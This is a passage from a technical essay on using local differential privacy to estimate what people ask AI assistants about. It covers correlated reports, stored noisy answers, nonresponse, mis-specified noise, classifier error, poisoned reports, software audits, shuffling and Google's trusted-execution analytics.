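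$$\operatorname{Corr}(Y_1,Y_2)=\frac{(p-q)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{\varphi(1-\varphi)}\operatorname{Corr}(X_1,X_2).$$

For health, the fraction is 0.0654 × 0.0196 / 0.1303, or 0.0098, so two requests that are always in the same category produce reports with a correlation of only about 0.01. The fraction also equals the effective sample size divided by the number of reports, 980/100,000. For writing, which has a larger share, the fraction is 0.082.

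If every source sends m reports and any two reports from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated share is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance given by the formula for independent reports. The table shows this factor for sources that never change category.

| Reports per source | Health | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 83 |

The first row represents a conversation of about ordinary length. In 12 hours of traffic to the reasoning model, Xiang and colleagues identified 57,205 multi-turn conversations, averaging 3.5 turns. Noise almost hides the dependence in conversations this short.

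Local privatisation does not remove the dependence among an agent's thousand reports. If 100,000 reports came from 100 agents that each stuck to one category, the standard error for health would be 1.47 percentage points, compared with 0.45 if the reports were independent. Asking each of the 100 agents once, without privatisation, would give a slightly smaller error of 1.40 points.

When sources differ in volume, the sum of their squared volumes divided by the total volume replaces m, and the heaviest sources dominate the result. Suppose the 29 heavy clients in Xiang and colleagues' data sent 90,000 of 100,000 reports in equal amounts, and the rest sent about four each. The result would be about 2,790. If each client kept to one category, the variance for health would be 28 times what it would be with independent reports, and the standard error would be 2.4 points. A client that is really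 a chatbot sends more varied requests, so the true factor would probably be lower.

This inflation matters when the analyst wants to generalise to other sources or to next month. For the share among the reported requests, the only error is the privacy noise, which is independent across reports, so the standard error stays at 0.44 points.

Reports from different users can be correlated too. When thousands of employees use the same company template, their requests may all fall into one category. *DualMap* (2026) compared two workloads and found that at least half of the prompt matched the opening of an earlier request in 76% of tool and agent requests and 48% of conversation requests. Requests that share text don't necessarily share a category, but the overlap suggests that the analyst should group reports by application as well as by user. Nixon and colleagues also saw many users of one model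 become active at the same times, and suggest that some may be related accounts that split traffic to stay within platform limits.

### Fewer reports, or weaker ones

The simplest remedy is for each device to report only one randomly chosen request per period. A heavy user then has the same ε per period as anyone else, and long conversations no longer inflate the variance. The ε values still add up across periods, so weekly reports at ε = 1 total ε = 52 over a year.

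The collector could keep the yearly total at 1 by asking a different 1/52 of the users each week. With 100,000 users, that leaves 1,923 reports a week and a standard error of 3.2 points for health. The average over the year would still be about as precise as a single survey of everyone.

Alternatively, every user could report every time with a smaller ε, but this gives much less accurate estimates than having a different group of users report each time with the full ε. Suppose the collector wants ten weekly estimates and allows each user a total ε of 1. If all 100,000 users report each week at ε = 0.1, the weekly standard error for health is 6.1 points. If a different 10,000 users report each week at ε = 1, it is 1.4 points.

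### Storing and reusing a noisy answer

A device can also draw its noise once and repeat the result. Under the coin rule, a person would toss the coins once, write down the answer and give it in every later survey. Giving the same answer a hundred times reveals no more than giving it once, so ε stays at 1.1.

RAPPOR stores a noisy version of each user's answer and adds fresh noise every time it sends a report. When Chrome reported users' homepages, it encoded each one as a string of 128 bits, replaced each bit with a random bit with probability 75%, and stored the result. For each report, it sent a 1 with probability 75% where the stored bit was 1 and 50% where it was 0. Without this second step, the stored string could act as an identifier and let the collector link a user's reports. Someone who gathers enough reports can work out the stored string, but the noise in that string still hides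 the true answer.

*Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) extends the two-step design to K-category randomised response and other rules. The analyst applies inversion twice, once for each layer. If the first layer uses p₁ and q₁, and the second uses p₂ and q₂, then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{p_1-q_1}\left(\frac{\varphi-q_2}{p_2-q_2}-q_1\right).$$

Averaging over time removes only the second layer. If the same 100,000 users keep their stored answers for a year, devices that drew a misleading label on the first day keep sending it all year, so the standard error for health cannot fall much below 0.44 points. If each report used fresh noise and users' habits stayed constant, a year of daily reports would cut the noise error to 0.02 points, but each user's total ε would be 365. An analyst who treated the year's stored answers as independent would report a standard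 error about 19 times too small.

Stored answers make changes over time easier to measure. Suppose the share of users reporting health rises from 2% to 3% because 1,000 of the users switch to it from "information" and nobody else changes. Without the second layer, the noise from everyone else cancels when the analyst subtracts one week from the next. The standard error of the change is about 0.07 points, compared with 0.63 points with fresh noise. The users who switched lose some privacy, because each has now revealed two stored answers.

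### What a changed answer gives away

Stored answers work best for people whose true value rarely changes. Each new value needs its own stored answer, so in the worst case a user's total ε is K times the ε of one answer. If the device sends the stored answer without a second layer of randomisation, any change in that answer proves that the user's behaviour changed.

Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe another risk with long stored strings. If the collector learns from another source what a user was doing one day, and later receives the same string from that user, it can infer with near certainty that the user is doing the same thing again. Their system, which Microsoft used for Windows, avoids this by having each device answer for only one or a few categories, so that many true values produce the same reply.

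The same system collects daily app use in seconds. To avoid storing a new answer nearly every day, each device rounds its count to a coarse scale with its own random offset, so small changes usually don't alter the rounded value. Because some devices round up where others round down, the rounding doesn't weaken the error guarantee for the average. A count of daily AI requests could use the same method.

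The resulting guarantee is narrower than local differential privacy. It makes a user hard to distinguish from others whose rounded values changed on the same days, with an ε that grows with the number of distinct values. In 31 days of data from three million people, Ding and colleagues found that more than two million had a rounded value that never changed for a given app. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern of changes shared with at most one other person. The collector can tell that those users are irregular, but not what they were doing.

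Randomly flipping a small proportion of the stored replies makes it harder to tell exactly when a habit changed. Flipping 10% raises the error bound by a quarter, and flipping a third triples it. This can hide whether the change happened on Monday or Wednesday, but it cannot hide a change that lasts for months.

Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues use local hashing so that each device stores one noisy answer per group of categories instead of one per category. With 100 categories and ε = 1 for each stored answer, the worst-case total privacy loss falls from 100 under RAPPOR to 2 with two groups. Switching between categories in the same group does not affect the reports. With 100,000 users, the standard error for a rare category before the second layer of noise is 0.68 percentage points with two groups and 0.61 with the best number of groups. The total of 2 covers which values a user has had,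 but not what the timing of the changes reveals.

### Combining many requests in one report

A device can also use all of a person's requests to produce one noisy message. Acharya and colleagues study this under a guarantee that protects all of the person's requests together. They prove that, for ε below 1 and enough users, m requests per user reduce the error as much as having m times as many users with one request each, apart from constant factors. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) expresses the same result as the number of users needed, which is proportional to K²/(mα²ε²), where α is now the target error.

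For a yes-or-no category, each device calculates the share of its requests in that category and uses randomised response to report whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose every user sends 100 requests and the threshold is 20%. If the true share rises from 20% to 22%, the share of users above the threshold rises from about 44% to about 63%. This 19-point change is much easier to detect through the noise than the original two-point change. The collector first uses some of the reports to find roughly where the threshold should be.

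The proof assumes that all users draw their requests independently from the same distribution, or very nearly so. This describes AI use poorly, because one person may mostly write code while another mostly asks about recipes. If each user's 100 requests all fall in one category, the threshold reveals only that category, and the other 99 requests add nothing. For larger ε, extra requests also barely help over a middle range of m, even when the assumption holds.

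Requests that depend on one another are less of a problem if each user's history eventually covers the full range of requests. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) studies learning under central differential privacy from sequences in which each item depends on the previous one. It finds that sufficiently long sequences can be treated much like independent samples. This might apply to a chat that moves between topics, but it would not apply to an agent that does one job.

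### Shares of users and shares of requests

Limiting everyone to one report also changes what the collector measures. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), just over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four weekly users sends such a message in a given week, and about one in twenty does so on a given day.

Rare uses show a similar gap between the share of users and the share of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures were 0.15% and 0.03% for signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot.

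Agents can widen the gap much further. Imagine 99,000 people who each send ten requests a week, with a 2% chance that any one is about health, and 1,000 agents that each send 10,000 coding requests. "How common are health questions?" then has three reasonable answers:

| Quantity | Value | What each device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one health request | 18% | Yes or no for the whole week |
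| Average share of a user's requests | 2.0% | One of its requests, picked at random |
| Share of all requests | 0.18% | Every request, or a fixed fraction of them |

The third design gives an agent a total ε of 10,000 if it reports every request at ε = 1. The collector could instead take one report per user and weight it by the user's number of requests, which the provider may already know from billing. But the 1,000 agents would carry 91% of the weight, and the 100,000 reports would give only as much precision as about 1,200 equally weighted ones. The estimate of health's share, which is 0.18%, would have a standard error of four percentage points.

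Treating agents separately is more practical. If their operators agreed to supply true category counts, only people's reports would need noise. People send 9% of the requests, so a standard error of 0.45 points in the estimate for people would contribute only 0.04 points to the standard error of the overall estimate.

### Users who never report

Erlingsson and colleagues received about 14 million reports a day from Chrome, but only from users who had opted in to sending usage statistics. Some AI clients, such as old app versions or programs that call the model from a server, may be unable to report. People may also turn reporting off because of what they use the assistant for.

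Suppose 40% of users in the running example opt in, but only 20% of those who ask about health. The health share among the people who report is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.20}{0.02\times0.20+0.98\times0.40}\approx1.0\%,$$

which is half the true share. (The 40% here applies to the users who do not ask about health.) With 100,000 reports, the standard error is 0.44 points, so the estimate is too vague for the error to be obvious. With ten million reports, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.1%. The extra reports have only made the analyst confident in the wrong number.

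Weighting can correct for differences in who opts in if the collector knows the relevant characteristics of the whole population. Suppose 60% of users are on phones, where 3% ask about health and half opt in. The other 40% are on desktops, where 0.5% ask about health and a fifth opt in. The true share is 2.0%, but the unweighted estimate averages 2.5% because phone users are overrepresented. Estimating each group separately and combining the results in the ratio 60:40 brings the average back to 2.0%. The variance rises by about 22% because the few desktop reports get more weight.

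Weighting works only if, within each group, opting in is unrelated to the category. If health users on both kinds of device were half as likely to report as everyone else, the weighted estimate would be about 1.0%. Weighting also can't account for a group that sends no reports. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example could not report, reweighting people's requests could not reveal that coding makes up 93% of the traffic.

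A nonresponse model lets the chance of reporting depend on the category itself. Let λ be the response rate of health users divided by that of everyone else, and s the health share among those who report. The true share is then

$$\theta=\frac{s}{s+\lambda(1-s)}.$$

If s is 1.0%, the true share is 1.0% when λ is 1, about 2% when λ is 1/2 and about 4% when λ is 1/4. All three cases produce the same distribution of reports, so the reports contain no information about λ. A Bayesian model would still return a posterior for λ, but it would be the same as the prior.

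Without any assumption about λ, the data constrain the true share very little. If 40% of all users report and 1% of them ask about health, the true share could be anywhere between 0.4% and 60.4%, depending on how many of the other 60% ask about health. To narrow that range, the collector needs evidence about the people who opted out, for instance by inviting a random sample of them to take a separate survey. Even a small sample could be more useful than millions of extra reports from people who had already opted in, as long as most of those invited take part.

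## Noise that differs from what the analyst assumes

If the devices use a slightly different noise rule than the analyst assumes, the estimated shares are wrong even if every user reports. The table shows the average estimate of the running example's 2% health share when the analyst assumes ε = 1.

| What the devices really do | Estimated health share |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule at ε = 1 | 2.0% |
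| Follow the rule at ε = 0.9 | 4.1% |
| Follow the rule at ε = 1.1 | −0.1% |
| 1% always send "other" | 1.4% |
| 1% always send "health" | 5.3% |

Even faults that look minor, like these, can cause large errors in the estimates. If reports use ε = 0.9 while the analyst assumes ε = 1, the chance of sending the true category drops only from 40.5% to 38.1%, but the estimated health share doubles. This error of 2.1 percentage points is nearly five times the standard error with 100,000 reports.

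### Why small faults have large effects

Inversion divides by p − q, so if a fault changes the reported proportion φ by Δ, the estimate changes by

$$\frac{\Delta}{p-q}.$$

Here p − q is 0.256, so the division multiplies every disturbance by 3.9. Changing one report from "other" to "health" adds 3.9 people to the estimated number of health users. A faulty client that always sends "health" adds slightly fewer, 3.3 on average, because an honest client would sometimes have sent "health" anyway. The multiplier is 8.7 at ε = 0.5 and only 1.1 at ε = 4. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains why strong privacy makes this unavoidable. Each message has to be almost independent of the user's data, so even a large change in the population changes the messages only slightly, and the collector has to amplify small changes to detect it.

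A wrong ε affects every category. Under K-category randomised response, φ − 1/K equals (p − q)(θ − 1/K) at any ε. If the real value of p − q is r times the assumed one, the average estimate is

$$\frac1K+r\left(\theta-\frac1K\right).$$

At a real ε of 0.9, r is 0.883, so every share moves about 12% of the way towards 20%. Writing only falls from 35% to 33.3%, while health doubles. The estimates still add up to 100%, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error.

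In a Dutch survey of 870 people on unemployment benefits, a programming mistake changed the noise added to the answers. Cruyff, Böckenholt and colleagues (2008), in *Accounting for self-protective responses in randomized response data*, describe how a computer rolled virtual dice to tell people whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed answer. Rule-breakers should have said "yes" with probability 0.917 and everyone else with probability 0.167, but the mistake made these 0.933 and 0.187. When asked whether they had deliberately applied for too few jobs, 168 people said "yes". The estimated share of rule-breakers would be 3.5% using the intended probabilities, but it is about 0.8% using the real ones. Cruyff and colleagues knew of the mistake and used the real probabilities.

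### Posteriors that are confidently wrong

A Bayesian analysis has the same problem. Suppose the true health share is 2%, and the devices use ε = 0.9 while the analyst assumes ε = 1. The 95% interval for the health share is about 3.2% to 5.0% with 100,000 reports, and about 4.0% to 4.2% with ten million. If the devices use ε = 1.1 instead, ten million reports give a 95% probability that the share is below 0.04%.

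Kulkarni and colleagues calculate their posterior from the reports and knowledge of the noise mechanism, so the interval does not account for the possibility that this knowledge is wrong.

An analyst who doubts the documentation can give ε a prior as well. With a normal prior centred on 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the posterior standard deviation for health rises from 0.45 points to about 1 point. Collecting more reports barely reduces this uncertainty, because they contain almost no information about ε.

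### Why the reports cannot reveal their own noise

Take a yes-or-no question that each device answers truthfully with an unknown probability p. The chance of a "yes" is

$$\varphi=(1-p)+(2p-1)\theta.$$

If y of N independent reports are "yes", the likelihood is proportional to φ^y(1 − φ)^(N−y), where φ is the probability that a report is "yes". The share θ and the noise level p affect the likelihood only through φ. Two combinations of θ and p with the same φ therefore give every possible set of reports the same probability, so the reports can't distinguish them, however many are collected.

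In the coin survey from the first section, 35% of people said "yes", and with p = 0.75 the estimated share was 20%. The same 35% would give an estimate of 12.5% with p = 0.7, 25% with p = 0.8, or 35% with no noise. If p is known to be above 1/2, the data rule out only values below 0.65, because those would make the share negative.

Adding categories doesn't solve this, because each new category adds an unknown share along with a new proportion. In the running example, any ε above 0.91 fits the expected counts perfectly, with a health share anywhere from 0% to 15.4%.

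People who ignore the instructions cause the same difficulty. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, point out that the usual designs produce a single proportion of "yes" answers, which is enough to estimate the share but not also how many people always say "no".

### Ways to measure the noise

The most direct solution is to include devices whose true answers are known. If a developer sets 10,000 test devices to "coding", the proportion that send "coding" estimates p. Using this estimate instead of the documented value adds an error of about 0.43 percentage points to the health share, roughly as much as the noise in 100,000 ordinary reports. Running the randomising code a million times on one machine cuts the added error to 0.04 percentage points. But this tests only the code as written, so it would miss old versions and altered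 clients in the field.

An easier option is to add a placeholder category that no request can belong to. Its true share is zero, so its proportion of the reports estimates q. With six categories, one of them a placeholder, 100,000 reports would give an estimate of ε with a standard error of about 0.02. Treating ε as unknown would then raise the standard error for health from 0.48 to 0.69 points, which seems reasonable given that the analyst would no longer have to trust the documentation. This method assumes that all devices follow the same rule.

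Survey researchers have mostly been concerned with people who ignore the instructions, and one of their solutions is to randomly split the sample into two groups with different noise. In Sayed and colleagues' example, people who have used doping should say "yes" with probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and the reverse for everyone else. If everyone follows the instructions, the two proportions of "yes" answers add up to 100%. Suppose they are 30% and 60%. The missing 10% are people who said "no" regardless, and solving the equations for the two proportions shows that another 20% followed the instructions and had used doping. The true share is therefore between 20% and 30%, depending on how many of that 10% had used doping.

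*A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a survey of triathletes that used this design, with birthdays as the source of randomness. Athletes answered the sensitive question truthfully with probability 0.25 in one group and 0.75 in the other, and otherwise said "yes". *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design* combines randomised response with direct questions.

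A developer could similarly assign each client one of two values of ε at random. The developer could then work out how many clients always send "no", provided the other clients apply both values correctly. If those clients also applied both values incorrectly, there would again be more unknowns than proportions.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers*, use groups of users with different ε to estimate the average of a number, such as a rating, when some users send false values. They use a version of expectation-maximisation to estimate the proportion of false reporters, the values they send and the direction in which they push the average. Each user gets a single ε at random. An earlier version asked every user for two reports, which would have let false reporters behave honestly in the one used to detect them.

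Asking each person several questions can also help, but only if the analyst assumes something about how the true answers are related. Cruyff and colleagues assumed that the number of rules each person had broken followed a Poisson distribution, and that some people said "no" to all five questions whatever the dice showed. They estimated that about 12% did so. Their preferred model implies that 34% of claimants had broken at least one rule, compared with 12% in a model with neither assumption.

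The 34% depends heavily on the Poisson assumption, and the simplest version of the model did not fit the data well. But there is independent evidence that people ignore the instructions. Cruyff and colleagues cite an experiment with outcomes fixed in advance, in which about 25% of people said "no" to a question on homosexual experiences when the design required "yes". In another study, everyone was known to have broken social security rules, but the randomised response estimate was only about 50%.

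### The classifier as a second source of error

The software that sorts requests into categories makes mistakes, and these work like another layer of noise, except that nobody chose the probabilities.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of health requests and wrongly labels 1% of other requests as health. If 2% of requests are really about health, the share it labels as health is

$$0.90\times0.02+0.01\times0.98=2.8\%.$$

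Before any privacy noise is added, more than a third of the requests labelled "health" are about something else, because requests on other topics are 49 times as common as health requests and some of them are mislabelled.

To correct for both layers, the analyst multiplies the classifier's error matrix by the channel matrix. With a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.10\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.731&0.269\\0.269&0.731\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.685&0.315\\0.274&0.726\end{pmatrix}.$$

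The combined matrix has rows for health requests and other requests, and columns for "yes" and "no" reports. On average, 28.2% of reports are "yes". Inverting the privacy noise alone gives an estimated health share of 2.8%, while inverting the combined matrix gives 2.0%. With 100,000 reports, the correction raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.35 percentage points, because the two rows are slightly more alike in the combined matrix than with privacy noise alone.

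The correction is only as good as the error rates, and these can change for several reasons:

- A model update can move the boundary between categories. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2% and the analyst keeps using 1%, the corrected estimate rises from 2.0% to 3.1% with no change in what people ask. During a gradual rollout, devices with the old and new versions need different matrices.
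- A classifier may work less well in some languages. If it recognises only 70% of health requests in French, the corrected estimate for French speakers would be about 1.6%, and they would wrongly appear to ask about health less often.
- The mix of requests can change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose it mislabels 10% of fitness questions as health but only about 0.5% of other non-health requests. If fitness questions double from 5% to 10% of non-health requests in January, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, and the corrected health estimate from 2.0% to 2.5%.

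Measuring the classifier's error rates requires requests whose categories are known, and a collector that receives only noisy labels has none. It could pay volunteers to share their requests for checking, and repeat this for each language and each new version of the classifier. Volunteers' requests may be easier to classify than private ones, so the measured error rates could still be too low.

### Dishonest reporters

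Someone who wants to change the published figures can do more damage by skipping the noise rule and choosing what to report than by lying about what they asked and then following the rule. If 1% of clients in the running example falsely claimed to have a health request, the estimate would rise to 3.0% if they followed the rule and to 5.3% if they skipped it and sent "health" directly.

Cheu and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Suppose m of N reporters are dishonest. Lying about their data changes the result by at most about m/N, with or without privacy. False reports can shift a yes-or-no estimate by an amount proportional to m/(εN), whichever local rule the collector uses, as long as each user reports without any back-and-forth. With K categories, they can shift the whole distribution by roughly

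$$\frac{m\sqrt K}{\varepsilon N}.$$

False reports can make the estimates useless once the proportion of dishonest reporters reaches about ε/√K, where K is the number of categories, ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor. For 100 categories at ε = 1, that is around 10%. The best privatisation rules come close to this limit, and others tolerate far fewer false reports. With the same settings, changing one report under plain randomised response shifts a category's estimated count by 59 people.

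One defence is to make each client prove that it followed the rule. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The client first commits to its category and some random numbers without revealing them. The server then sends its own random numbers, and the client returns its noisy report with a proof that it used both sets. The client therefore cannot keep redrawing the noise until it gets a result it likes, and the proof would also expose a client that used the wrong ε.

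A dishonest client can still see its report and decide not to send it. Sun and colleagues prove that, for RAPPOR and Hadamard response, such withholding does less harm than unrestricted false reports by a factor proportional to √K. Some other rules, including HST, show no such improvement. Their protocol's average delay was below half a second per client, but they measured the computation on server hardware, so phones may be slower. An earlier system prevents selective withholding by hiding the report from the client, but it took more than 20 minutes of computation on each side for a yes-or-no question. No proof of this kind can show that the client started with its true category.

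*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) notes that false reports do more harm when ε is small, and proposes a system with trusted processors in which dishonest users can lie only about their data.

The collector can also check the reports for signs of manipulation. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) add up the estimated counts that are too large to be explained by noise, and suspect manipulation if the total exceeds the number of users. They ran 40 trials for each setting, half of them with false reports. For plain randomised response, the test was right in 88–100% of trials, even when only 1% of users sent false reports. For three other rules, they tested false reports designed to look normal. The test was right in at least 98% of trials with 5% or more false reporters,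 but with 1% it was no better or barely better than chance in six of nine settings.

These tests used lists of 296 to 1,496 categories. In the running example, the method would probably find nothing, because the five estimates add up to 100% whether health is at 2.0% or 5.3%. Li and colleagues also found that forcing the shares to be non-negative and add up to 100% repaired manipulated estimates better than other strategies. That would not help here either, since the manipulated shares already meet both conditions.

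When the clients cannot be changed, Sun and colleagues suggest checks on the collected reports, such as looking for RAPPOR reports that are unusually similar to each other. In their experiments, these checks reduced the error, but by less than proofs did.

### Examining the software

In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) investigated what Apple's software actually did. Apple had announced that it was using local differential privacy but had not disclosed ε. The researchers found configuration files listing an ε of 1 or 2 for each type of data. By changing these settings and watching the program run, they confirmed that the randomising code for emoji and new words used the listed values. They could not fully check the algorithms because they had only the compiled program.

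They also found that the settings allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day for the four uses Apple had first announced, and that Apple could change the settings without telling anyone. Between two minor releases, the daily limit on new-word reports rose from one to two. A test version of iOS 11 raised ε for each emoji report from 1 to 2. An analyst has to keep track of such changes. If half the devices in the running example moved to ε = 2 and the analyst still assumed ε = 1 for all of them, the analyst would estimate 44% for writing and −8.7% for health.

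Apple has since published daily values for several uses, including the 4 for emoji and the 16 for new words in Ted's list. Outsiders can learn from these values what the software is meant to do, but not whether every installed version does it.

Mistakes in privacy software are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites bugs in many implementations, some of which destroyed the privacy guarantee completely. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) lists wrongly calibrated noise as one of four categories that cover most privacy violations. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023), Arcolezi built a tool for auditing local methods and found a bug in an existing Python package.

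An audit that runs the software many times can test whether its outputs reveal more than the stated ε allows. It can detect too little noise but not too much, because extra noise does not break the privacy guarantee. A device running at ε = 0.9 would pass an audit for ε = 1 and still double the estimated health share. The analyst therefore needs a test that detects either more or less noise than the documentation states.

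### Checks the analyst can run

The first check is for frequencies outside the range that the assumed noise allows. Under five-category randomised response at ε = 1, every category should get between 14.9% and 40.5% of the reports, apart from chance. In the Dutch survey, 122 people said "yes" to a question about undeclared work, although the dice alone should have produced about 162, which is strong evidence that some people ignored the dice. But the check can easily miss a fault. If the real ε were 0.9, "health" would get 15.9% of the reports, which is within the expected range.

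Comparing client versions can catch faults that affect only some devices. If the developer assigns two versions at random, the two groups of users should have the same true shares. Suppose each version sends 50,000 reports, one at ε = 1 and the other at ε = 0.9. The proportion of "health" reports would differ by about 0.54 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.23, so the comparison would probably reveal the problem. If users choose when to update, a difference may instead reflect what the two groups ask about. The comparison also cannot find a fault that both versions share.

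The last check is to repeat the analysis with other plausible values of ε. The table shows the results for the expected counts in the running example, where the devices actually use ε = 1.

| ε the analyst assumes | Writing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 37.0% | −0.4% |
| 0.95 | 35.9% | 0.9% |
| 1.00 | 35.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.05 | 34.2% | 3.0% |
| 1.10 | 33.4% | 3.9% |

Writing is the largest category in every row, so a developer could safely publish that result without knowing ε exactly. The health estimate, however, more than triples as ε goes from 0.95 to 1.05. Unless test devices or a placeholder category have measured ε more precisely than that, the analyst should publish the health share as a range of about 1% to 3%, before adding any margin for random error.

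## Local noise compared with other ways of measuring AI use

Local noise may let an analyst say only that a share lies between 1% and 3%. Several other methods would give a more precise estimate, but they all require users to trust somebody with more than a randomised answer.

### Apple's polls about emoji prompts

Apple's Genmoji polls apply local noise directly to AI requests. When a device does not give the true answer about a prompt fragment, it picks another fragment or "no match" at random. Apple uses the results to test its models on the kinds of prompts people type, including ones that combine several things, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". The reports carry no IP address or account identifier. Apple never receives the prompts, so users only have to trust the software on their own devices.

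It is hard to judge how strong this protection is because Apple's description doesn't give ε, the number of devices, a limit on how often one device answers or a margin of error. Apple does say that hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover it, but very different designs would fit that statement. Suppose Apple asked a simple yes-or-no question and accepted a term only when its estimated count was four standard errors above zero. About 400 people would need to use the term in a poll of 10,000 devices at ε = 1, and about 550 in a poll of a million devices at ε = 4. A single answer can shift an observer's odds by a factor of 2.7 in the first design and 55 in the second.

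Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale*, an older account of its analytics, explains that Apple sets an ε for each event and limits how many records a device sends per day. Tang and colleagues, who examined Apple's software in 2017, pointed out that both numbers matter. They cited a proposal by Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan for an "Epsilon Registry", where companies would disclose such settings. NIST, the US standards agency, has since drafted a similar plan. Its *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposes a public database in which contributors describe deployments. An entry for Genmoji with the four missing figures would let outsiders work out both the protection and the error.

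### The same privacy with less noise

In the running example at ε = 1, local noise typically moves the count of health users by about 440, compared with about 1.4 for central noise. The central figure assumes Laplace noise, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε when one user can change one count by one.

The comparison slightly favours the central method. Local differential privacy hides which of two categories a person belongs to, and moving someone between categories changes two counts, so central noise has to double to 2.8 users to give the same protection. That is still less than a hundredth of the local noise, and small enough to detect a category with only ten users, which local noise would completely hide.

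Shuffling is a middle course. Each device randomises its answer, but lightly, and sends it to an intermediary that removes all identifying details and mixes the reports together. The collector sees how many reports name each category but not who sent which, so each person's answer is hidden among everyone else's. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* quotes a theorem on how much this helps. If n devices each use a local parameter ε_L, the shuffled reports satisfy central differential privacy with an ε given by

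$$e^{\varepsilon}-1=\frac4n+4\,(e^{\varepsilon_L}-1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n\,(e^{\varepsilon_L}+1)}},$$

apart from a small failure probability δ. The formula holds as long as ε_L is not too large for the number of devices. With 100,000 devices and δ of one in a million, a local ε of about 6.4 gives a shuffled ε of 1.

| Method, with 100,000 users | Typical noise in the health count |
|---|---|
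| Local noise at ε = 1 | 440 users |
| Local noise at ε = 6.4, then shuffling | 13 users |
| Central noise at ε = 1 | 1.4 to 2.8 users |

With shuffling, users' privacy depends on the intermediary removing names from the reports. If it left the names on, the collector would see who sent each "health" report, and 92% of those reports would be true. Each user's privacy also depends on the number of other real users, because reports from fake participants don't help to hide theirs. If the collector controlled 90,000 of the 100,000 devices, the theorem would guarantee no more privacy than the local ε of 6.4. Google's keyboard combines local noise with shuffling. Apple removes identifiers from Genmoji reports, which may have a similar effect, but it gives no figure for it.

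### Google's sealed servers

Google has tried to get the accuracy of central noise without anyone at the company seeing the data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system built on trusted execution environments. These are parts of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the program running inside, a process called attestation. The system works like this:

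1. The device fetches an encryption key and checks that it came from a key service, running in a trusted execution environment, whose code appears in a public log.
2. It encrypts the data and uploads it with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the ε they must apply.
3. The key service releases decryption keys only to the programs on that list.
4. Inside the sealed environment, an open-weight language model from Google's Gemma family reads one upload and answers a question about it, such as what its topic is. The software then resets the model before the next upload.
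5. Another sealed program adds up the answers, adds noise and releases the totals.

The developer can change the question in step 4 at any time. The noise in step 5 hides the contribution of any single upload, so even a question that singled out one person would reveal little. The policy therefore does not need to specify the question. An outsider can verify that the privacy rules were in force, but cannot tell from the policy whether the model sorted the data sensibly.

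The noise must be proportional to the most that one upload can add to the totals, so the system caps each upload's contribution. It can set the cap at roughly the 83rd percentile of contributions in a random sample of uploads. This step needs noise too, as Cheu and colleagues show with an example. Alice's upload counts towards either "normal" alone or both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 99 fake uploads, of which 82 count towards one category and 17 towards two. The 83rd percentile then equals the number of categories Alice's upload counts towards, so a cap computed without noise would reveal whether hers counts towards "embarrassing".

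Google uses the system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that the developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. Phones upload some transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. A Gemma model with four billion parameters then sorts the transcripts into topics. The published example uses ε = 1.

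Lagzdin and Ramage call this ε a "user-level" guarantee, but the technical paper says the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. The two are equivalent only if each user's data goes into a single upload. Someone whose phone sent ten transcripts separately would have a worst-case total ε of 10. Google plans to let the server group uploads by user and week, using an identifier inside the encrypted data.

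The paper also acknowledges that the system does not yet protect against side channels. An operator who cannot read the memory may still learn something from how long the encrypted files are, how long the programs run or which parts of memory they use. And users have to trust the chip maker not to collude with Google.

Central noise should be a minor source of error here. If each of 100,000 transcripts counts towards one topic, the noise changes a topic's total by about 1.4, but a model that mislabels 1% of the transcripts could change it by up to 1,000. Lagzdin and Ramage give no error rate for the classification. Classifying on a server is an advantage over local noise, where the phone has to do it, because a server can run a larger model. Google is adding support for models with over 20 billion parameters.

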